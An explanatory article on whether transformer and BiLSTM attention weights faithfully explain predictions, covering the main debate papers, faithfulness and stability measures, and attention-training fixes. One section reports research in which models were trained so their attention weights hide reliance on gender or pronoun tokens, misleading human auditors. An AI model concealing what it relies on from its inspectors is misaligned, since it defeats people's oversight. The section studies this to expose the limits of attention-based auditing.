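# Stable and faithful substitutes for attention weights as explanations of transformer predictions

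## What attention weights are and why they are read as explanations

Attention weights are numbers that a neural network computes as it processes a text. Each weight sets how much one piece of the text contributes to the next step of the computation. The transformer, the network design behind almost all current language models, computes these weights in every layer. Researchers have long read them as explanations, taking a large weight on a word to mean that the word mattered to the output. That reading is disputed because the weights can shift with the random seed used in training or with a trivial edit to the input, and an experimenter can often change them without changing the prediction. Several groups have therefore proposed replacing the raw weights with substitute scores for the same pieces of text, which are meant to explain predictions better.

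### Inside a transformer

A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design, with a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens for English-German translation. A lookup table turns each token into a vector, 512 numbers long in the paper's base model, and a stack of layers then updates that vector. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state.

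Attention is the part of each layer that moves information between tokens. An attention head multiplies every hidden state $h_j$ by three learned matrices and so obtains three shorter vectors for each token: a query $q_j$, a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. To update token $i$, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token $j$. The result is one score per token. A function called softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total, which makes all the results positive and makes them sum to one. Scores of 1.79, 1.10 and 0, for instance, have exponentials of about 6, 3 and 1, so the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The head then adds up the value vectors in those proportions:

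$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})},\qquad \text{head}_i=\Big(\sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j\Big)W_O$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight, $d$ is the dimension of the key vectors, and $W_O$ is a fourth learned matrix that maps the result back to the size of a hidden state. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the dot products from growing too large when $d$ is large. Otherwise, softmax would put nearly all the weight on one token and leave almost no gradient to learn from.

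A layer runs several heads in parallel, eight in the original model, each with its own matrices and weights. In the notation of *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024), the layer sums the outputs of its heads and adds the sum to the existing hidden state, an addition called the residual connection. A feed-forward network then computes a second update for each token separately, and the layer adds that too. After the last layer, another matrix turns a hidden state into logits, the unnormalised scores for the possible outputs, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) still writes the attention head and the residual sum this way for current language models, leaving out normalisation and the encoding of word order.

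Attention weights describe only part of what reaches the next layer, because the residual connection carries a token's earlier hidden state forward without passing it through attention. Each token also has many weights. The encoder of the original transformer has six layers of eight heads, which makes 48 separate maps, each with a weight for every pair of tokens. A 20-token sentence therefore has 19,200 weights, and someone has to choose among them or combine them to get a single measure of a word's importance.

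### The classifier of the early debate

Most of the early argument about attention as explanation concerned a much simpler model. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mainly studied text classifiers with one attention layer on top of a recurrent network, which processes a text token by token and carries a running state along. Theirs was a BiLSTM, a pair of such networks that run over the text from opposite ends. It produces one hidden state $h_t$ for each token. The attention layer gives each hidden state a score, softmax turns the scores into weights $w_t$, and the classifier works on the weighted sum:

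$$y=\sigma\Big(\theta\cdot\sum_t w_t h_t\Big)$$

The vector $\theta$ holds the classifier's learned coefficients. For a two-way decision such as positive or negative, $\sigma$ is the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns a logit $z$ into a probability.

The score usually comes from a small neural network applied to each hidden state (additive attention) instead of a dot product. The choice seems to matter little here, since Jain and Wallace tried both and found generally comparable results. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) repeats this finding in its review of the debate. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) kept the same architecture in their reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*. *SEAT* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2022), which proposes a more stable attention vector, also kept the pooling layer but tested it with BERT, a pre-trained transformer encoder, as well as with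 a recurrent network.

This pooled design is close to a best case for reading weights as explanations. It has exactly one weight per token, and no residual connection bypasses the attention layer, so everything the classifier receives has passed through the weighted sum. Multiplying $\theta$ into each term of that sum gives the logit as $\sum_t w_t(\theta\cdot h_t)$, so each token adds its weight times its own classifier contribution $\theta\cdot h_t$.

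Take a film review of three tokens, "gripping", "funny" and "slow", with the weights computed above.

| Token | Weight $w_t$ | Contribution $\theta\cdot h_t$ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| gripping | 0.6 | 2 | 1.20 |
| funny | 0.3 | 1.8 | 0.54 |
| slow | 0.1 | −1 | −0.10 |
| Sum | 1.0 | | 1.64 |

The logit is 1.64, and $1/(1+e^{-1.64})$ is about 0.84, so the model gives the review an 84% chance of being positive. "Gripping" received twice the weight of "funny" and six times that of "slow", but the weights alone do not show that "slow" lowers the logit, or that "funny" is almost as positive as "gripping" before weighting.

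### Why the weights came to serve as explanations

Convenience is a large part of why attention weights are read as explanations. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, note that attention gives one weight per input token and that the weights are easy to extract. The model already computes them to make its prediction, whereas the alternatives need extra computation. Gradient methods, which measure how fast the output changes as each token's vector changes, need a backward pass through the network as well as the forward one. Occlusion methods blank out each token in turn and so need $n+1$ forward passes for $n$ tokens, or 180 for a review of 179 tokens, the average length in one of the film review datasets that Jain and Wallace used. Bastings and Filippova consider this advantage small, because a gradient takes one line of code in a standard library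 and a backward pass still takes very little computation.

Attention weights are also natural to read as shares of responsibility because they are positive and sum to one, for example 60% "gripping", 30% "funny" and 10% "slow". They are easy to show in a heat map, where words with larger weights get a stronger background colour. Jain and Wallace print one for a hostile film review that ends with a complaint about wasted time. The model's output is 0.01, which means almost certainly negative, and the word "waste" is strongly coloured. They say it is tempting to conclude that this word was largely responsible for the output. In transformers, each weight belongs to a pair of tokens, and *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) describes two common ways to show this, a heat map of the whole matrix and a graph that lists the tokens in two identical columns and joins them with lines.

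Reading attention weights as explanations began in machine translation, where the researchers who introduced attention plotted which source words the model drew on for each translated word. The plots often lined up words with their translations. Vaswani and colleagues published similar plots for the transformer and wrote that self-attention "could yield more interpretable models", since some heads appeared to follow the grammar of the sentence. In 2019 Jain and Wallace listed half a dozen papers that claimed interpretability on the basis of attention. Despite the dispute that followed, people still widely use the weights to debug models and analyse their behaviour, according to *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026), a review of how transformers fail.

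### What to ask of a substitute

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that the plausibility of an explanation, such as a heat map, should be kept distinct from its faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. An explanation can have either without the other. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case, because nothing about it prompts the judge to doubt it.

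Jacovi and Goldberg also imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. It would help people make better decisions, because the highlights look sensible only when the answer is correct, but the highlighted tokens have nothing to do with how the model works. For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness. Researchers who propose substitutes for attention mostly have model developers in mind, and a developer looking for a fault needs to know what the model used, even if it was something silly.

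Besides faithfulness, these researchers aim for stability and closeness of prediction. A stable explanation changes little after a trivial change to the input, the addition of a little noise to the token vectors, or retraining of the model from a different random seed. The model's prediction can be stable when the explanation is not, and vice versa, so it matters whether an experiment measured the stability of the explanation scores or of the output. Closeness of prediction is how well the outputs of a model that uses the substitute agree with those of the original model. It applies only when the substitute replaces the raw weights inside the model, because a score map computed afterwards produces no prediction to compare.

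Jacovi and Goldberg find that published tests of faithfulness rest on a few assumptions that are seldom stated. One is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Under this assumption, an unstable explanation, which changes greatly between two near-identical inputs with the same output, is unfaithful. Another assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. If so, an explanation that leads to different decisions from the model's own is also unfaithful.

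A substitute for attention weights can be stable and closely match the original predictions without being faithful. A map that gives every token of every text the same score is perfectly stable, but it does not show which tokens influenced a prediction. Closely matching predictions do not prove faithfulness either, since different weights can lead to the same output. Faithfulness therefore needs a separate test.

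Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as yes-or-no, because an explanation is an approximation that leaves information out and will always be wrong on some input. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. Most of the measures below at least give a degree of faithfulness.

### The measures

Suppose someone proposes the scores 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 as a substitute for the raw weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in the film review.

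Top-k overlap is the share of the $k$ highest-scoring tokens that two score vectors have in common. Hu and colleagues use it to check that their substitute still gives its highest scores to the same tokens as raw attention. In the example, the top two tokens are "gripping" and "funny" under the raw weights but "gripping" and "slow" under the substitute, so the top-2 overlap is 0.5. The top-1 overlap is 1 because "gripping" ranks first under both. Top-k overlap measures resemblance to raw attention, which is desirable only to the extent that raw attention was right.

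Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) compares two whole distributions, here two sets of attention weights $a$ and $b$. With $m$ as their average,

$$\text{JSD}(a,b)=\tfrac12\sum_t a_t\ln\frac{a_t}{m_t}+\tfrac12\sum_t b_t\ln\frac{b_t}{m_t}$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 for identical distributions and at most $\ln 2$, about 0.69, regardless of text length. The JSD between the raw weights and the substitute is about 0.033, which is small. Wiegreffe and Pinter used JSD to compare the weights of classifiers trained from different random seeds, and it has become the usual measure of an explanation's stability.

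Researchers usually compare predictions using total variation distance (TVD), which is half the summed absolute difference between two probability distributions and runs from 0 to 1. Replacing the raw weights with the substitute changes the film review's logit to 1.00 + 0.36 − 0.30 = 1.06 and lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.838 to 0.743. The probability of "negative" rises by the same amount, so the TVD is 0.095. TVD can measure closeness of prediction, by comparing the original model's output with the substitute's, or stability of the prediction, by comparing outputs on clean and perturbed inputs.

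Comprehensiveness and sufficiency test faithfulness by ablation, that is, by removing tokens from the input and measuring the effect. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for explanations of language models, defines both using the probability that the model gives to the class it originally predicted. Comprehensiveness is the fall in that probability after removing the tokens marked as important, and higher is better. Sufficiency is the fall after keeping only those tokens, and lower is better.

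The film review example assumes that removing tokens doesn't change the scores and contributions of those that remain, which would not be true of a real network. Removing "gripping" leaves weights of 0.75 and 0.25, a logit of 1.10 and a probability of 0.750, so comprehensiveness is about 0.09. Keeping only "gripping" gives a logit of 2 and a probability of 0.881, so sufficiency is about −0.04, which is negative because the model became more confident with less text.

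Both results depend on how many tokens count as important. Removing "funny" as well raises comprehensiveness to 0.57. DeYoung and colleagues either set the number to the average length of the passages that human annotators marked in the dataset, or average the results over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens. For comparison, they also report results for random scores, which on film reviews had a comprehensiveness of 0.058 and a sufficiency of 0.330 when averaged over those percentages.

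*On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP* (Yin, Shi and colleagues, 2021) proposes an alternative to removing words, partly because removal leaves broken text of a kind absent from the model's training data. Its sensitivity score keeps every token in place and measures the smallest perturbation to the vectors of the tokens ranked as important that flips the prediction. A lower score is considered better because a small perturbation should be enough if the model really relies on those tokens. In the film review, suppose that the weights stay fixed and that a perturbation of size 1 lowers a token's contribution by 1. Bringing the logit down to zero then takes a perturbation of about 2.7 on "gripping" (1.64 divided by 0.6) and 16.4 on "slow", so an explanation that ranks "gripping" first gets the better score.

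Finding the smallest perturbation exactly is not feasible in a real network, so Yin and colleagues approximate it with a step-by-step search along the gradient. They repeat the search for different numbers of important tokens and report the area under the resulting curve. For BERT on a standard set of short film reviews, random rankings scored 0.853 and a ranking by gradient size scored 0.546.

The same paper has a separate stability score. To compute it, a search replaces words with synonyms to reorder the explanation as much as possible while barely changing the model's output. The score is the rank correlation between the original and new orderings, so 1 means the search found no synonym swap that changed the order.

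## How raw attention weights fail as explanations

Experiments support the two main criticisms of raw attention weights, which are that the weights can change without changing the prediction and that they are unstable. Researchers disagree about how much each problem counts against using attention as an explanation.

### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing them should change the output. They tested both expectations, mainly on their BiLSTM classifiers.

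To test whether attention agrees with other measures of importance, they ranked the tokens of each text by attention weight and compared that ranking with two others. One ranked tokens by the size of the gradient, computed with the attention weights held fixed. The other used leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes, in total variation distance (TVD), when a token is deleted. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. On long film reviews from IMDb, the average τ was 0.37 for gradients and about 0.30 for leave-one-out scores. For gradients, it was between 0.35 and 0.47 on most of the other classification datasets, but only about 0.1 on newsgroup posts about baseball and hockey.

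The recurrent network seems to be the main cause of the low τ values. It mixes words together before attention weights them, so a large weight on the hidden state at "waste" is not quite a weight on the word "waste". In a simpler classifier with no recurrent network, where each hidden state depends on only one word, attention agreed much better with gradients, with τ between 0.65 and 0.81 on the classification datasets. Noise could also lower τ, because most words in a long text hardly matter and their ranking is more or less arbitrary. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this, and they also say that neither gradients nor leave-one-out scores are the truth about importance. But the same noise should weaken the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores, and those two agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either, by 0.2 or more on average.

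Jain and Wallace then shuffled each text's attention weights among its tokens 100 times, kept the hidden states fixed, and recorded the median change in the output. For many texts the change was close to zero, even when the original weights were concentrated on one or two words. It was 0.006 for the hostile film review described earlier.

They also searched for the most different weights that would still give nearly the same output, by maximising the JSD from the original weights while keeping the output within a TVD of 0.01 of the original (0.05 for question answering, which has more possible answers). For a large share of texts, the JSD came close to its maximum of 0.69. In the hostile review, the search moved the weight from "waste" to "was", and the output stayed at 0.01. A heat map of the new weights would highlight "was", an implausible reason for the same prediction.

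The earlier three-word film review shows why this is possible. Weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on "gripping", "funny" and "slow" gave a logit of 1.64. Weights of 0, 0.943 and 0.057 give the same logit, although "gripping" now appears to have no effect. The JSD between the two sets is about 0.30. A two-way classifier uses only one number from the weighted sum, and a review of 179 tokens has 178 weights that can vary freely, so a great many combinations produce that number. In a transformer, alternative weights for an attention head must reproduce a whole vector, but with enough tokens the weights still cannot be recovered from the output.

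Some predictions did depend on the weights. In the task of detecting diabetes from hospital discharge summaries, a few words are strong evidence of the disease. When the model predicted diabetes, moving the weight to other words usually changed the prediction. Jain and Wallace regard this as an exception.

### Removing the highest weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used an easier test of attention. They ignored the input words and checked only whether the weights show which hidden states matter to the part of the model after the attention layer. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and reran the final classification layer. Their models sorted questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics and predicted the ratings of reviews from IMDb, Amazon and Yelp.

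Serrano and Smith's main model applies attention to the words of each sentence and then to the sentences, and they tested the sentence weights. Removing the sentence with the highest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one. In the few cases where it did not, the two weights tended to be close. The weights therefore carry some information. But the difference in effect was often close to zero, even when the highest weight was 0.4 above the other. In 84 to 90% of test texts, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the predicted class. Serrano and Smith think repetition explains part of this, since a question about sport may mention it in several sentences, any one of which is enough to classify the question.

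Repetition matters less when many weights are removed, so Serrano and Smith removed hidden states one after another, starting from the highest weight, until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should change the prediction with few removals. Ranking by attention took fewer removals than a random order, but ranking by gradient (how fast the output changes with each weight) usually took fewer still. Serrano and Smith trained 16 models with an encoder, a network that mixes information between tokens before the attention layer. In ten of these, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking for more than half of the texts. In all 16, it needed fewer at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more.

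Some models applied attention to all the words of a text at once, often several hundred. When such a model had a recurrent encoder, Serrano and Smith often had to remove a large fraction of the hidden states before the prediction changed, even though softmax puts most of the weight on a few. That fraction was much smaller when the encoder mixed each word only with its two neighbours on either side, and smaller still when there was no encoder. With no encoder, attention ranked the hidden states about as well as gradients did, or better. As in Jain and Wallace's result for the simpler classifier, attention weights explain predictions better when the model mixes words less before attention.

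### Models trained to hide what they use

The alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found have a weakness, which is that no model ever produced them. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models that produce misleading weights by themselves. They chose a set of forbidden tokens for each task and added a penalty to the training loss:

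$$R=-\lambda\ln(1-s)$$

Here $s$ is the total attention weight on the forbidden tokens and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. At $s=0.9$ the penalty is about $2.3\lambda$, and at $s=0.01$ it is about $0.01\lambda$, so training pushes the weight on those tokens towards zero. For models with many heads, Pruthi and colleagues penalised either the average weight across heads or the largest one, in case an auditor inspected every head.

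The experiments used tasks in which the forbidden tokens were known to help. One task was to distinguish surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, using data in which gender was a strong clue. A BiLSTM classifier was 96.4% accurate with the gender words and 93.3% accurate without them. Normal training put 50.3% of the attention weight on those words. Training with the penalty reduced that share to 0.08%, and accuracy stayed at 96.4%.

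A second task provides stronger evidence because pronouns alone determined the right answer. The BiLSTM classifier scored 63.3% without the pronouns and 100% with them. After training with the penalty, it still scored 100% while placing less than a millionth of a per cent of its attention weight on the pronouns.

BERT was just as easy to manipulate. In one task, each film review came with an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia, and the forbidden tokens were the review itself. Without the review, BERT could only guess. The penalty cut the largest attention weight on the review from 96.2% to under 0.01%, while accuracy only fell from 90.8% to 90.7%. The BiLSTM classifier's accuracy fell much further, from 76.9% to 60.6%, perhaps because the model was too small to learn both to classify the reviews and to keep its attention off them.

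Pruthi and colleagues also worked out how the models got round the penalty. The BiLSTM copied information about the pronouns into the hidden states of neighbouring words. When the researchers set the weights on the pronouns to zero after training, the BiLSTM still classified over 99% of texts correctly. A simpler model, with attention directly over word vectors, could not copy information between words, and its accuracy fell to about 50% in the same test. It had made the pronouns' vectors longer, so that even a tiny weight on them affected the prediction. In the three-word review, a weight of 0.006 on a word that contributes 200 adds 1.2 to the logit, the same amount that "gripping" adds with a weight of 0.6 and a contribution of 2.

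The manipulated weights also misled people. Three graduate students looked at highlighted biographies and judged whether gender had influenced each prediction. They said yes for 66% of predictions with ordinary attention and for none with the manipulated weights. They rated the trustworthiness of the manipulated highlights at 2.67 out of 4, compared with 3.00 for the ordinary ones. The sample was very small, but the students agreed almost perfectly.

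These experiments are good evidence that small attention weights on certain tokens cannot prove that a model ignores those tokens when its developer has a reason to hide their use. They are weaker evidence about models trained in the normal way, since nothing in normal training rewards small weights on useful tokens.

### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter found Jain and Wallace's correlation results convincing but objected to the alternative weights. They argued that training fits the attention layer and the rest of the network to each other, so an experimenter who detaches the weights from the parameters that compute them is no longer testing the same model. Jain and Wallace had also made up new weights for each text separately. This gave them far more freedom than a real model has, because a real model must compute the weights for every text from one set of parameters.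 Jain and Wallace had acknowledged that the trained attention layer might be very unlikely to produce such weights.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that attention provides *an* explanation, not necessarily the only one, so a second explanation does not make the first false.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then ran four tests of their own on binary classification tasks. The simplest fixed all the attention weights at the same value and trained the rest of the model as usual. If the model performs just as well this way, it did not need attention, and its attention weights can explain little about its predictions. On two news datasets, fixing the weights lowered F1 by less than 0.01. F1 is an accuracy score between 0 and 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms. They dropped both datasets as unsuitable for the debate. A second test compared models trained from different random seeds to measure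 how much the weights vary with the seed alone.

The third test used the attention weights from a trained BiLSTM as fixed weights in a much simpler model that processes each word without context. They helped the simple model more than weights it learned itself, which would not happen if the BiLSTM's weights were arbitrary.

In the last test, Wiegreffe and Pinter corrected Jain and Wallace's search by training a complete second model, the adversary, to match the original's predictions on every text while making its attention weights as different as possible. Its loss was the TVD between the two predictions minus $\lambda$ times the divergence between the two sets of weights. They also used the adversary's weights as fixed weights in the simple model. The table gives the results for $\lambda=0.001$. All figures are F1 scores except those in the JSD column, which measure how far the adversary's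 weights are from the original's.

| Dataset | BiLSTM, normal attention | BiLSTM, uniform weights | Adversary | JSD | Simple model, normal BiLSTM weights | Simple model, uniform weights | Simple model, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.690 | 0.646 | 0.753 | 0.404 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.938 | 0.576 | 0.931 | 0.873 | 0.932 |
| SST (short film reviews) | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.815 | 0.623 | 0.824 | 0.812 | 0.592 |
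| IMDb (long film reviews) | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.905 | 0.615 | 0.905 | 0.863 | 0.700 |

The objection holds up well on diabetes, where the adversary loses a good deal of accuracy at this setting, but not on IMDb. There, the adversary is as accurate as the original and its predictions differ by an average TVD of only 0.022, yet its attention weights are nearly as different from the original's as two sets of weights can be. A real model can therefore have very different attention and make nearly the same predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept this. They say Jain and Wallace's method considerably exaggerates how easy the weights are to manipulate, but the results should still worry anyone who wants attention to provide the one faithful explanation of a prediction.

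The simple model is their best evidence in favour of attention. On both film review datasets, it performed worse with the adversary's weights than with uniform ones, and best with the normal weights. Normal training therefore puts weight on words that are informative about the answer, but this doesn't quite show that the BiLSTM used those words. A BiLSTM can move information to neighbouring positions, as it did in Pruthi and colleagues' experiments. Weights on those positions would be useless to a model without context, even if they accurately described the BiLSTM's computation.

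The reply therefore leaves much of the criticism unanswered. It does not dispute the weak correlations between attention weights and gradients or leave-one-out scores. Its objection to swapping weights after training applies partly to Serrano and Smith, who also changed weights in trained models, though only by removing some and rescaling the rest. The objection does not apply to Pruthi and colleagues, whose models computed the misleading weights themselves.

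### The same question in language models

Nearly all of these experiments used classifiers, most of them with recurrent networks. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) changed the attention weights in language models that predict the next token. They raised the share of attention on function tokens (articles, prepositions and punctuation marks) by adding a constant to each one's score before the softmax in every head of every layer.

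At the highest setting, the average weight on function tokens five positions back rose by 16 to 24%. This did not change the performance of GPT-2 or the smaller of two Llama 3.2 models. In OPT-1.3B, gains and losses at different distances roughly cancelled out. The larger Llama model seemed to get slightly worse, though Dangal and Shakya tested it with only two seeds. Function tokens do matter to these models, since inserting commas at clause boundaries improved predictions 40 to 80 tokens later. Dangal and Shakya conclude that function tokens matter through the information in their hidden states, not through how much attention they receive.

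The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the percentages make it seem. In OPT-1.3B, the 16% rise in average weight was small in absolute terms, from 0.0113 to 0.0131. They also report no effect on behaviour at distances of 40 to 90 tokens, but did not check that the weights had changed there. Because they altered finished models, Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection applies to them too.

How well attention identifies the important tokens in newer models seems to depend heavily on the task. *ICE* (2026) tests the faithfulness of explanations by giving each one a win rate, and classes anything below 50% as anti-faithful. Attention in GPT-2 scored 44.0% on IMDb reviews and 70.8% on news articles, while attention in Llama 3.2 scored 71.3% on the reviews and 56.0% on the news.

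### Weights that change with the seed

Wiegreffe and Pinter's seed test compared the attention weights of eight classifiers that differed only in their random seed. On the SST dataset, the weights were similar across seeds. On the diabetes dataset, they varied widely for patients without the disease, presumably because those records contain no telltale words for the weights to concentrate on. Very different weights for such a record are therefore weak evidence of manipulation, since changing the seed can also produce them.

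Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, ran a similar comparison with ten seeds and found that, on average, 40 to 60% of the most important tokens differed between models. They found much the same instability with gradients and with LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple model around it, so the problem was not specific to attention. To reduce this instability, they averaged the model's parameters during training.

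Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) studied the same question in small GPT-style language models in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*. They trained 26 variants from scratch, with between 2 and 12 layers, using 50 seeds for each variant except the two 12-layer ones, which had five each.

Comparing heads between models is awkward, because the third head in one model has no reason to do the same job as the third head in another. Bali and colleagues therefore looked for the best match. They ran 100 prompts through both models and, for each prompt, wrote out a head's attention weights as one long vector. They then computed the cosine similarity between that vector and the vector of every head in the same layer of the other model. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors are proportional and, for weights, 0 when they do not overlap at all. They averaged it over the prompts, kept the best-matching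 head, and averaged the result over all the other seeds:

$$S_h=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n\neq m}\ \max_{h'}\ \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\cos\big(A_h(p),A_{h'}(p)\big)$$

Here $A_h(p)$ is the vector of weights of head $h$ on prompt $p$, $m$ is the model that contains $h$, $h'$ runs over the heads in the same layer of model $n$, $P$ is the set of prompts and $N$ is the number of seeds. For example, the weights (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) have a cosine similarity of 0.93 with (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) and 0.45 with (0, 0.943, 0.057). Keeping only the best match somewhat inflates the scores, because one of several candidates may be similar by chance and two heads can share the same match.

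In a model with eight layers of eight heads, average stability was about 1.0 in the first layer and only about 0.70 in the fifth. The other deep variants had a similar dip in the middle layers, and it was larger in deeper models. Longer prompts lowered the scores further. Allowing matches from any layer raised them only slightly, so the heads had not simply moved to a different depth. Bali and colleagues also switched heads off one at a time and measured how much worse the model predicted text. In later layers the unstable heads tended to be relatively more important, though the correlations were small and noisy. If that holds up, some of the heads that most need explaining also differ most between seeds.

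Weight decay, a common training technique that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, reduced the problem. Bali and colleagues tried it because layers with larger query matrices tended to be less stable. Larger queries produce larger scores, which softmax turns into more extreme weights. The researchers compared Adam, a standard training algorithm, without weight decay against AdamW, a version of Adam, with a decay of 0.1. Stability rose clearly in the 8-layer and 12-layer models and in variants without feed-forward networks, and the models predicted text about as well as before. The shallower models with feed-forward networks gained little. The learning rate also differed between the 12-layer runs, but not between the 8-layer runs, so weight decay may not account for all of the improvement in the 12-layer models.

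The residual stream, the running sum of layer outputs that makes up each token's hidden state, was consistently more stable than the heads that feed into it. Bali and colleagues had to use a different measure for the residual stream, centred kernel alignment, which calculates how similar the hidden states for each pair of prompts are within one model and compares that pattern with the other model's. This measure ignores rotations of the hidden states, so its scores are not on the same scale as those for the heads, and the size of the gap means little. Still, the result fits the fact that models with different heads behave so similarly, since different attention patterns seem to add up to much the same hidden states.

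### Instability across models and within one model

Instability across retrained models is not by itself a fault in an explanation method. If two models trained from different seeds make the same prediction for different reasons, a faithful explanation has to differ between them, because the same explanation would be wrong about at least one.

Several experiments suggest that much of the variation comes from the models. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, fine-tuned 200 transformers for each task and kept those that were equally accurate. They explained predictions only for texts on which all of these models agreed, using a method that traces the output back through the layers. The method is deterministic, so any difference between explanations of the same text had to come from the models.

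When one name in each sentence gave away its class, the explanations were almost identical across models. They were less alike for a class that could be recognised only by the absence of a name, where each explanation's correlation with the mean of the others averaged about 0.7. A model with no decisive word to rely on can probably reach the same answer in more than one way.

In *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), five BiLSTMs trained from different seeds on online course data performed equally well, but their explanations gave very different importance to the same features. Changing the explanation method's seed while keeping the model fixed made much less difference.

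Kadem and Zheng (2026), however, in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, list as one requirement for faithfulness that an explanation should not change between functionally equivalent models. This is reasonable if equivalent models also reason alike, which is one of the assumptions Jacovi and Goldberg identified. Bali and colleagues' results cast doubt on this assumption for attention heads, at least in the middle layers.

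The purpose of the explanation also matters. A developer debugging one model can ignore other seeds, but a researcher who trains a model on medical records to learn about a disease needs findings that hold up after retraining, because a pattern found in only one model may have nothing to do with the disease.

Instability within one model is harder to justify because the parameters are the same. If a trivial edit reorders the important words but barely changes the prediction, there is less reason to think that the model has switched to a different line of reasoning. Softmax makes such changes easy. In the three-word review, raising the score of "funny" from 1.10 to 1.79 changes the weights from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to about 0.46, 0.46 and 0.08. "Gripping" had twice the weight of "funny" and now has the same weight, but the probability of a positive review rises only from 0.838 to 0.843. The new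 weights accurately describe what the attention layer did, but a reader of the heat map would think that something important had changed.

Sometimes the prediction is unstable as well. When Hu and colleagues slightly perturbed the input of models with ordinary attention, the predictions changed a great deal. In such cases the change in the explanation may be accurate, and the problem is the model's own instability.

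## Training attention to be robust, distinct or sparse

One way to get better explanations from attention is to train the model so that its attention weights are more informative. Researchers have tried changing the training loss, the optimiser and the attention layer. The resulting weights explain the retrained model rather than the original, so it matters whether the retrained model is still accurate. Its attention also needs a separate test of faithfulness.

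### Training against the worst perturbation

Adversarial training exposes a model to small changes chosen to do as much damage as possible. Kitada and Iyatomi (2020), in *Attention Meets Perturbations*, applied it to the attention scores $\tilde a$ of Jain and Wallace's BiLSTM models, before the softmax. For each training text, the method looks for the perturbation $r$, one number per token, that raises the loss $L$ the most without exceeding a total length of $\epsilon$. An exact search would be slow, so the method takes one step along the gradient $g$ and then trains on both versions of the text:

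$$r=\epsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert},\quad g=\nabla_{\tilde a}L(\tilde a),\qquad L_{\text{total}}=L(\tilde a)+\lambda L(\tilde a+r)$$

Kitada and Iyatomi set $\lambda$ to 1 and tuned $\epsilon$ on validation data. In the three-word film review, with $\epsilon=1$ and "positive" as the right answer, the perturbation lowers the scores of "gripping" and "funny" by 0.63 and 0.14 and raises the score of "slow" by 0.77. The attention weights change from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to about 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27, and the probability of "positive" falls from 0.838 to 0.755.

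A model can learn to resist perturbations of its attention scores in two ways. It can spread the scores so far apart that a perturbation hardly changes the attention weights, or it can make the hidden states so similar that the weights hardly affect the prediction. Only the first way helps the weights explain the prediction. Kitada and Iyatomi found that adversarial training tended to concentrate attention on a few words, which is consistent with the first way.

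Their second, "interpretable" version builds the perturbation from differences between scores. For each token $t$, the vector $\tilde d_t$ contains the differences between that token's score and every score in the text, scaled to length 1. For "gripping", the differences 0, 0.69 and 1.79 become 0, 0.36 and 0.93. The perturbation of token $t$ is $\alpha_t\cdot\tilde d_t$, and the search looks for the most damaging coefficients $\alpha$ with total length at most $\epsilon$. Kitada and Iyatomi argue that the scaling magnifies small differences and so produces effective perturbations even when all the scores are close. The formulas do not seem to support this. Because $\tilde d_t$ has length 1, the coefficients can produce any perturbation of length at most $\epsilon$ and no larger one, exactly as in the first version. Differences in results between the two versions presumably come from the approximate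 search or from tuning.

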